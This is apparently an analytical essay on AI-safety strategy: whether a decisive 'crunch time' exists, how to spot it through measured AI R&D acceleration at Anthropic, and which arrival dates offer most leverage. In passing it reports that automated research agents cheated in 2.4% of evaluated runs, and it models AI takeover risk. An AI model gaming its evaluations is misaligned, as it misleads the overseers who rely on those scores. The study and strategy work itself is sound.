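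Security is a more mixed case. AI can help patch software quickly, but protecting the AI models themselves may take longer. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2023 that information security was well short of what advanced AI required and could take years to build up. Later security improvements also couldn't undo a theft. A stolen model that was safe at the time could become dangerous, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of a model without a costly new training run.

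Karnofsky saw a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, and he thought it unrealistic to expect sufficient protective measures by then. He thought even decades might not be enough, because protection also required breakthroughs in alignment science whose timing nobody could predict. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global pause. Since they didn't, he favoured responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out conditions under which they would stop. He expected good regulation to be very hard to design, so he wanted someone to make a first attempt that others could improve on. Rules can therefore have serial depth too, since the second version depends on experience with the first. But an early start helps only with measures that people can finish in the time available, so for breakthroughs that may take decades, Karnofsky's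 argument is more a reason to slow AI down.

The public also needs time to become familiar with an idea, and people need time to work out how to put it into practice. Ord gave a Cold War example when he spoke to Wiblin in July 2026. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to have fewer nuclear-capable bombers, but each needed proof that the other had reduced its numbers. Somebody eventually proposed sawing the aircraft in half and dragging the halves apart with tractors, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks this could not have been an early proposal, because governments first had to accept destroying weapons they had already built. He complained that many people who call a US–China agreement on AI impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day.

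An AI system might think of the saw in seconds, but that would not necessarily shorten the years it took two governments to become willing to use it. Cotra expects a similar limit on negotiations. AI could help find terms that suit both the US and China and ways to enforce them, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, reach a decision they felt good about and ratify it. If diplomats met early, they could have less to do in crunch time, even if they had nothing to sign yet.

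Whether trained people belong on this list depends on what they will do once AI does most of the research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two models. In the additive model, humans and AI each contribute part of the research needed to solve alignment. If humans do 100 units and AI does 10,000, making the humans 10% better raises the total by only about 0.1%. In the multiplicative model, humans direct the AI and judge its results, so output depends on human understanding multiplied by AI labour. The same improvement then raises output by 10%, and early research is valuable for what it teaches the researchers as well as for its findings.

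One reader who supported the multiplicative view found language models useful only for questions he could almost answer already, because he could then recognise the many wrong answers. Another doubted that human supervisors would limit progress for long. He preferred to work on scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems on work too hard or too extensive for people to check directly. He argued that better oversight would let researchers on every problem use stronger models at the same level of risk. The post's author objected that nobody can measure that risk without more basic science. All three argued from intuition and personal experience. A recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that human guidance will always multiply what AI can do.

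### Whether AI will make today's work obsolete

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do a common kind of safety research on their own. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write up a method, train the model for about half an hour and submit it to a separate evaluator, then use the score to choose what to try next. The score combined three to five public benchmarks so that an agent had to improve on all of them. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

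For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $128, excluding the chips used for training, while eight hours of a human researcher's time at $150 an hour cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

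The comparison favours the agents, which could revise their methods after seeing the scores, whereas the humans had one attempt. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they detected cheating. Even so, the difference in cost is large enough to matter. A researcher who spends this year looking for a slightly better way to train sycophancy out of a small model may be doing work that AI can already do for very little money. The argument that AI will redo work cheaply is strong for well-specified technical problems with a clear measure of success and quick experiments.

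But people first had to specify the work by building the benchmarks the agents relied on. When the agents trained against a single benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, AI finds promising methods, and humans refine them. A good benchmark built early becomes more valuable as AI labour gets cheaper, because more agents can use it.

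Other research has no such measure of success. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a picture, but human judgement is systematically wrong on the hardest ones. The researchers place two essential parts of alignment among the hardest: deciding what a test on a safe model implies about a dangerous one, and making a single estimate of risk from many pieces of evidence that may all share the same mistaken assumption.

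They argue that handing these tasks to AI could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Agents that share the same training may also make the same mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors. Most physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But developers might deploy a dangerous AI before discovering that its safety assessment was wrong.

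Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic errors in this work too, so starting now doesn't guarantee that humans will do it well. But an early start gives them time to propose ideas, find out that some are wrong and try again before anyone has to rely on them. In particular, researchers need a way to train and check AI on fuzzy tasks before they can safely leave those tasks to it. Cheap AI labour can help them develop one, but they can't simply wait for AI to supply it, because they would have no reliable way to judge the result.

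*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful. It argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people mostly have to judge it by thinking about it, but automated experiments could help a great deal in learning how to automate it too. If that is right, the set of problems that need early human work will gradually shrink as AI improves.

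One researcher who studies how to detect unusual activity inside AI models has applied this reasoning to his own work. He worries that future AI could do much of it, and that people may not need it to use the first highly capable systems safely. If both are true, he should postpone the work until AI can speed it up. For now, it would be better to work on methods of using those first systems safely, or on concepts that people can't safely leave AI to develop but that AI could use once people had developed them. His example is a sound definition of a good explanation of what a model is doing, which would let AI search for explanations that met it. But he thinks such concepts are hard to develop without some experiments, and he doesn't trust his predictions about automation enough to change his plans completely.

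A reader of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* came up with a similar list of work to do before crunch time. It includes oversight methods that people need before they can safely speed up research with AI, policy and conceptual work that AI will struggle to speed up at all, and theoretical problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can work on. Like work on a benchmark, early work on these theoretical problems complements AI labour and would lose much of its value if no AI labour followed.

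People can also start automating safety work now. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that using AI for this work should already be a priority. It distinguishes automating processes that humans have designed from automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. Someone who designs a process for AI to run this year gets results immediately and can give the process to better models later.

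Finally, work that AI will eventually redo still has some value if the deadline comes first. Suppose, in the earlier example, that AI makes a unit of today's work worthless by 2036 but can't redo it by 2028. The unit loses the 0.00008 it would have been worth in the late case but keeps the 0.0002 from the early one, which is 2.5 times the value of a late unit. Today's work loses all its value only if AI can redo it in time in both cases. AI may well be able to do that for the training methods that Chen and colleagues tested, but not for a stockpile nobody has built or a treaty nobody has negotiated.

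## Doubts that there will be one decisive period, or that anyone could recognise it

Advocates of early work and of late work both compare a decisive final period with the years before it. In *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, Hadshar lists several other ways the important decisions could be spread over time, and asks how anyone would know which pattern they were living through.

### One period, several or none

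The most important decisions may already have been made. If OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a race between companies that nobody can now stop, the best chance to influence that race has passed, and resources saved for later cannot recover it.

Humans might instead lose power to AI systems gradually, so that the decisions people can still influence matter a little less each year. There would then be no decisive moment to wait for, because this year would always be a better time to act than next year.

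The decisions might also come in several clusters. A country could write its main AI law in 2027, negotiate a treaty in 2029 and decide in 2032 whether a company may deploy a dangerous model. A donor who thought 2027 was crunch time and spent everything then would have nothing left for the treaty. One who waited for the biggest cluster might miss them all, since she could only tell afterwards which was the biggest.

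Even a single cluster might not fall at the same time for everybody. Hadshar thinks that people in government and people in AI laboratories could have influence at quite different times. A congressional aide may have most influence in the months before a vote, and a laboratory researcher in the weeks before a training run. Hadshar doubts that the patterns would differ wildly between individuals, and suggests that the term could still be useful within one field, such as AI governance in Washington. This objection is less serious than the others, because the aide and the researcher can each plan for their own crunch time and lose only a shared signal to act at once.

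The length of the period matters as much as its date. If crunch time lasts a day, the useful preparation is to have someone the decision-maker already trusts, with a memo already written. Nobody could hire staff or run a long experiment, and a billion dollars would be of little use. In five years, people could train researchers, test their methods, pass a law and amend it if it worked badly. The number of decision-makers also affects what to prepare. Private persuasion suits one actor making one decision, while thousands of actors making thousands of decisions might call for a public campaign or a technical standard. Hadshar thought these cases might differ so much that people would do better to think about them separately than to call them all crunch time.

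Some preparations are useful in nearly all of these cases. Hadshar favoured actors having plans ready for particular events, because those events could happen whether or not the decisions were concentrated in one period. Of the patterns she lists, gradual decline is the hardest for anyone holding a reserve, because they never get a reason to stop waiting.

### A period nobody can identify

Hadshar also describes two people trying to judge whether crunch time has started. One person's probability jumps from 5% to 65%, which gives her a cue to act, while the other's stays around 48% indefinitely. Hadshar concludes that whether a concentrated period exists doesn't really matter if nobody is confident enough that it does.

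She gives several reasons why the uncertainty might last. The crucial information may be private to one company. Incentives may distort what people believe, and AI systems may be doing strange things that make the situation harder to understand. People may also not have agreed beforehand on what the signs would be. In January 2023 she hadn't seen any work on concrete signs and hoped somebody would do it. A crunch time that only one laboratory knows about is also very different from one that 5% of the educated public has recognised.

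Waiting for a named milestone, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), won't solve the problem. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel where the moderator defined AGI as AI that could do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of about ten panellists thought AGI would more likely than not arrive by 2030. Soon afterwards, eight panellists said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them on this, they retreated to milder definitions and said that we more or less had AGI already. People who think AGI has already arrived and changed little won't treat its arrival as a warning.

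### The signs Cotra wants companies to report

Cotra would rather watch how companies use AI internally. Executives like to announce what share of their code AI writes, but this figure can be high while a human still has to approve every change. She is more interested in the share of changes that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. A rise in that share shows that the systems are becoming more capable and that the company is deferring to them more. She also wants to track how much higher-level authority companies give to AI, because research can go only so fast while people have to manage and approve it.

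The sign Cotra trusts most is measured research productivity. If a company finds that it is discovering insights faster than before, she considers that a very late but very clear signal, and thinks the company should definitely sound the alarm at that point. Companies could measure part of this with randomised trials that give some teams a new model earlier than others. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, had already run a randomised trial with outside software developers and found that AI slowed them down. Cotra didn't expect that result to last, but she was glad that somebody had begun checking impressions against measurements.

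Cotra doesn't think benchmarks will lead anyone to raise an alarm. Scores on a benchmark climb steeply and level off near the maximum, then researchers write a harder one and the cycle repeats. Even if a system got full marks on every benchmark of the time, she would not conclude that it could take over the world. Companies also tend to publish scores when they release a product, which may be long after they started using the model themselves. She would like them to publish their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they have released anything.

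The more informative figures are harder to get. Companies have reason to withhold them, because reporting rapid discoveries invites rivals to copy their work and reporting slow ones may drive investors away. A third party could publish combined figures for the industry, but there are so few leading companies that people could guess each one's share. Research money was not an easy remedy either. In late 2023 Cotra invited funding proposals for realistic benchmarks and, separately, for other kinds of evidence such as surveys and trials. The second call drew much less interest, which she thought was because good measurements are hard to think of.

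Cotra also wants the evidence to be public. A government office with 10 or even 50 staff might not interpret it quickly enough, or persuade anyone to listen. She has in mind a discussion like the one about COVID, or the weeks of argument after Joe Biden's debate performance in 2024. It would help greatly if a well-known sceptic looked at the data and changed his mind. Safety researchers in San Francisco have stayed well informed through rumours at parties, but a politician in Washington or Brussels can't use rumours to justify a costly measure.

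### What companies and outsiders found in 2026

For most of 2026 the evidence came from Anthropic's accounts of itself. In the spring the company took seriously an estimate that its Mythos model had made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if its staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and judged this very unlikely. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

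In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the numbers, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public. According to The Decoder, human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Cotra's first sign was only half present, because AI wrote most of the code but human review still slowed its approval.

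In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. Cotra had expected this problem with benchmarks.

Anthropic then published something closer to her second sign. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who led it. Such a steep rise would still be informative if the ratings were consistent, but nobody outside the company could check whether they were.

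METR published the first detailed outside measurement on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data on models, computing and staff. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

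METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining the models' scores on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Benchmarks were useful here because METR looked at how fast the combined score was rising and had scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

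Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated the company's progress, making the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part at the start. The staff it interviewed described AI mainly as an assistant. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training fully on its own.

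Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He may well be right, but then safety-minded people will often have a reason to withhold the best evidence for an alarm.

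### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

The published figures can look contradictory because they measure different things: twice the progress, eight times the code and, in informal polls of Anthropic staff, about twelve times the productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a modest rise in overall progress could require a very large rise in researchers' speed. Cotra had joined METR by then, but did not work on its assessment or see the unredacted version.

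Overall progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole gain. Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in methods:

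speed-up in labour ≈ (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

She then raises this to roughly 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and finding new ones at the same rate then takes more work.

Cotra notes that her result is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported. But the match is weak support, because METR had found a similar survey unconvincing in May and the calculation is very sensitive to the rate of overall progress it starts from. If AI caused the entire acceleration and the adjustment for harder ideas is left out, Cotra's assumptions imply that labour sped up only 2 to 2.5 times when overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, but 16 to 25 times when it is 3 times as fast. METR considered both rates of overall progress plausible.

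It is also unclear whether this acceleration will feed on itself. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists who had written a paper on the question said that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Progress might instead fizzle out for lack of data or computing power, but they didn't find the evidence for any such limit overwhelming. They avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to fully autonomous progress. An alarm based on that term would therefore be no clearer than one based on "AGI".

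### How late the signal came

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the August report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached this threshold. By early November it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

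METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looks back at Anthropic's models of mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic may therefore have missed the crossing by several months, even though it had all the data and was watching for a threshold it had set itself.

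People outside had even less chance of noticing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The faster pace became clear only when internal models were included. METR dates it from October 2025 and published its findings about 13 months later, in November 2026. If a 12-month takeoff of the kind Cotra describes had begun that October, it would have ended before the report appeared. The comparison is a little harsh, since AI probably wasn't the main cause at first and no one can tell a new trend from noise without some months of data. But those months still delay any alarm based on measured progress.

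Forecasters had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz, who was not himself surprised by METR's figure. Cotra came third among more than 400 people in a survey of AI forecasts for 2025, but by March 2026 she had published "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", according to Cognitive Revolution. If people this good at forecasting keep being surprised, a plan that relies on foreseeing crunch time a year ahead looks unsafe.

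Even so, 2026 went better than Hadshar's bleakest case, in which only one laboratory knows. An outside team gained access, and newspapers in several countries reported its findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in September for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that several rival companies supported him, but that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The signal reached powerful people but did not produce the agreement that Cotra wanted from it.

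Whether crunch time has begun depends partly on the definition. If it starts when AI begins to speed up AI research substantially, METR's findings are good evidence that it has started at Anthropic. If it starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated that research, the trigger Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, it had not started by the autumn of 2026. METR's findings don't help answer Hadshar's question of whether the important decisions are concentrated in this period.

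### Earlier alarms

People were asking whether crunch time had come well before there were measurements to argue about. In one early discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor looked at what the main organisations were doing. Open Philanthropy was still funding several causes, 80,000 Hours ranked biological risks equal to AI alignment, and the Future of Life Institute was funding PhDs, which take years. The contributor inferred that there was no consensus that crunch time had come. This is a sensible way to find out what experts believe, but a poor way to tell when crunch time has begun, because organisations change course slowly and may all stay put if each is watching the others.

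A much more urgent forum post in early 2025 argued that there was a good chance crunch time was beginning. It cited shorter timelines, the new Trump administration, reasoning models that improve when they run for longer, the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap imitation of them, and vast spending on data centres. It claimed that together these made many governance strategies obsolete. It advised people to give much less weight to plans that needed several years, and to consider jobs inside the leading companies, since outsiders would have less and less access to the best models.

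The post's predictions have held up better than its advice. METR's estimates put the start of the acceleration later that same year, and Anthropic did go on to use models internally that were better than anything it had released. But one commenter disputed the advice about where to work, replying that researchers outside the companies were mostly better placed to do research than those inside, and that freely available models had moved closer to the frontier. The advice on long projects also had a drawback, since someone who abandoned a two-year project that winter would have had nearly enough time to finish it by December 2026.

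A forecast that comes true late can still damage the forecaster's credibility. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. One forum commenter later distrusted Anthropic's claims about acceleration partly because this prediction had missed and, in the commenter's view, Amodei had refused to admit it. Anthropic says Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. That figure covers only one company, but it suggests that Amodei was more wrong about the date than about the direction.

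### Too early or too late

The most lasting harm from a false alarm may be loss of trust. Cotra observes that people who expect slow change already explain the opposing view by saying that every generation thinks its new technology will transform everything, yet growth has so far carried on much as before. Each false alarm gives them another example and makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

The more obvious loss from a false alarm is money. Wiblin imagined a foundation that saw early signs of runaway progress, spent $10 billion on AI labour, and achieved nothing because the runaway progress never happened. He expected that fear of this would make him dither. Cotra agreed, and added that Open Philanthropy's procedures weren't designed for such a decision. A junior employee usually finds a potential grant, which then needs two to four layers of approval. She also worried that grantmakers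 who got little help from AI in their own jobs would have no first-hand sense that the time had come.

Exhaustion is a third problem. A team can work nights and weekends for three months but probably not for three years. If it starts working that hard two years early, its best people may be worn out or gone when they are needed.

A missed alarm costs whatever people could have achieved in the time they lost. In a 12-month window, each month of hesitation uses up a twelfth of the time, and the first months may be the most valuable because people have the most control over AI then. These costs give a rough rule for when to act. Let p be the probability that crunch time has started, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting is better when

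p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

Some steps, such as drafting an emergency plan or arranging access to computing power, take few resources. If missing the chance to take such a step would do 20 times as much harm as taking it needlessly, it is worth taking at any probability above about 5%. If someone is considering spending a whole reserve, and a false alarm would do as much harm as missing the real period, the threshold is 50%. Hadshar's person who hovers at 48% should therefore take nearly every step short of the largest irreversible ones. Hadshar goes too far in saying that a period nobody is confident about hardly matters, because how confident people need to be depends on what they are about to do. Preparation has one of the lowest thresholds, and Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, a policy research institute, said in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its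 own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare.

The rule treats each alarm as if it were the only one, which makes a quick response look better than it is. Suppose a donor with $1 billion spends half of her remaining money whenever the probability reaches 20%, and each alarm does have a 20% chance of being true. The chance that the first three are all false is 0.8³, or about 51%. In that case, she has $125 million left when the fourth alarm comes.

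She could wait for confirmation before spending, but that takes time. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, after months of data had already accumulated. A three-month check would use up a quarter of a 12-month window but only a twentieth of a five-year one. If the window is shorter, people will have to act on weaker evidence and will be wrong more often.

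## Timelines: which arrival dates give the most leverage

People who can't count on a clear signal have to decide in advance which arrival dates to prepare for. The obvious choice is the likeliest date, but people may be able to change the outcome more in some scenarios than in others. How much a scenario should count in a plan depends on both:

weight of a scenario = its probability × your leverage in it

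According to Ord's essay for Forethought, Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implied a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms. The next term was the most likely. But if an hour of work achieves twice as much when AI arrives in the current term as when it arrives in the next, the current term gets a weight of 0.56 (2 × 0.28) and the next term 0.35.

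Leverage also depends on who is acting and what they do, so someone comparing two plans would estimate what each achieves in every scenario, multiply each estimate by the scenario's probability and add up the results for each plan.

### The case for favouring early arrival

In a reply to Ord under the forum copy of Forethought's essay, Greenblatt explained why he favoured focusing on early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He agreed with Ord that people should take a wide range of dates seriously, but thought most should still focus on the early ones.

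One reason is that few people are working on the problem now, a factor Cotton-Barratt's model also includes. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, because a researcher who assumes a 2028 arrival can design her work around today's language models, companies and governments. Greenblatt also expects people to think more practically about events that are close. He thinks that AI is more dangerous if it comes early, and that most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater.

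He added that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, and that the reverse is less often true. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, similarly argues that someone who prepares for 2028 has time to make a new plan if AI hasn't arrived by then, but someone who prepares for 2040 doesn't if it arrives in 2028. Work such as community building is an exception, because nobody can rush it at the end.

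One reader doubted that planning for early arrival does so little harm. The reader argued that Anthropic and other companies use the belief that powerful AI is coming soon to justify reaching the frontier themselves, and that they then push it forward. This objection is weaker against early safety research than against early safety plans that involve building the most advanced models.

Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument from danger depends on how high the risk is. For example, if the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as people put in more work, extra work helps most when the odds are about even, because the curve is steepest in the middle. Leverage is then proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of takeover.

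Suppose the risk is 40% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late. Leverage is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 early and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 late, so early arrival gives 2.7 times as much. If the risks are instead 95% and 50%, the figures are about 0.05 and 0.25, and late arrival gives about five times as much. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree that early arrival is more dangerous but disagree about which arrival date to focus on.

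Delaney gives other reasons to plan for later dates: many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence in ten years, and the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI. But Delaney finds the reasons to plan for earlier dates slightly stronger, and tentatively suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Greenblatt's forecast, that would be early 2029, about two years before his median.

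### When the important decisions come

The arrival date isn't quite what people need to know, because important decisions will come both before and after it. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, published in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, therefore proposes forecasting when people will make the decisions that matter most. In a conversation with the post's author, Greenblatt endorsed rough figures for how this importance is spread over time. The author then multiplied them by guesses about leverage:

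| When the decisions come | Share of importance | Leverage | Importance × leverage | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

Greenblatt puts 40% of the importance after 2036, even though he thought AI research would more likely than not be fully automated by about March 2031. If people survive the arrival of dangerous AI and remain in control, they will still have to decide how to use it to improve and protect civilisation, so work done after it arrives could still matter.

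Adjusting for leverage moves most of the weight from the last period to the first. Multiplier says its multipliers are quite possibly totally wrong. The author adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. If early work had only twice the normal leverage and late work half, the shares would be much more even, at 32%, 26%, 21% and 21%.

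The 44% is also a poor guide to how many people the field should assign to the period before 2029. Early leverage is high partly because so few people are preparing for early arrival, and it will fall as more people do. The figures are more useful to one person deciding where to add her own effort. The post's author wasn't sure that the field's existing division of effort differed much from the one the figures imply.

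### Forethought's three scenarios

Greenblatt compares how much risk people can remove at different dates. MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in the January 2026 note for Forethought that people should also consider how good the future would be if they succeeded. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and leave aside how likely each is.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, the world will look much as it does today. One of the current leading American companies will probably develop it, and no binding international agreement will be in force. The safety community will be fairly rich but unable to spend most of its money well in the time left. If it arrives by 2035, China may be ahead, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. People will have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. If it arrives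 by 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead. The safety community will have had 20 years to learn and save, but it may struggle to find useful ways to spend its money.

In each scenario, people can reduce the chance of an AI takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor call takeover impact. They can also improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, perhaps by preventing a coup, which they call trajectory impact. If a takeover makes the future worthless, then

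expected value = chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future without one

Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 0.8 and the value of the future if we avoid it is 0.25, where 1 is the best possible future. Raising the chance by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the expected value, while raising the value by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. Each kind of work is worth more when the other problem is going well, so people who work on preventing takeover need to consider how good a future they would be saving.

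To estimate that value, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all of it lies in futures close to the best possible. They then estimate the chance of avoiding four failures over roughly the next century, assuming no AI takeover. Each estimate also assumes that people have avoided the failures in the rows above it:

| Chance of | 2027: Taylor / MacAskill | 2035: Taylor / MacAskill | 2045: Taylor / MacAskill |
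|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures to reflect well or to reconcile different values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
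| Value of the future, as they report it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's figures for 2035, for example, give 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27.

Taylor's reasoning about concentrated power shows why the middle date can be the best. She and MacAskill define extreme concentration as fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources. China or the US might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could resist it. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining one, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. She gives the US an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. For 2035, the US coup risk falls to 10% because institutions have had more time to prepare, and the total is about 21%. For 2045, China's chance rises to 50%, and the total rises to about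 27%.

A future without a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 one only if they could cut it there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. That future is also worth more in 2035 than in 2045, by a factor of 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill, so work aimed at 2045 would have to remove 58–93% more risk than work aimed at 2035 to match its leverage. Taylor's 1.93 looks too high, however, because her four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which lowers the ratio to about 1.75.

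These thresholds cover only leverage, so choosing a plan also depends on how likely each arrival date is. If a planner thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, work aimed at 2027 has to remove 2.6 to 3.1 times as much risk as work aimed at 2035 to be the better choice. If she thinks 2027 is twice as likely, that falls to about 0.65 to 0.77 times as much.

### Different advice for different people

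MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass the threshold for 2027. In that scenario there won't be time to train anyone else, so people who already understand the problem will be scarce. This is a judgement rather than a calculated result, because they don't estimate how much more risk such people could remove. The advice is also already dated, because the end of 2027 was 23 months away when Forethought published the note but under 14 months away by mid-November 2026. That rules out many projects that were feasible in January.

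For funders, they favour dates closer to 2035. Spending tens of billions of dollars well in two years is hard, but a longer period gives new organisations time to grow. Takeoff may also be slower if AI comes later, so funders might have longer to buy AI labour. But governments and other donors would also have had more time to start working on takeover risk, leaving less for safety-minded funders to do.

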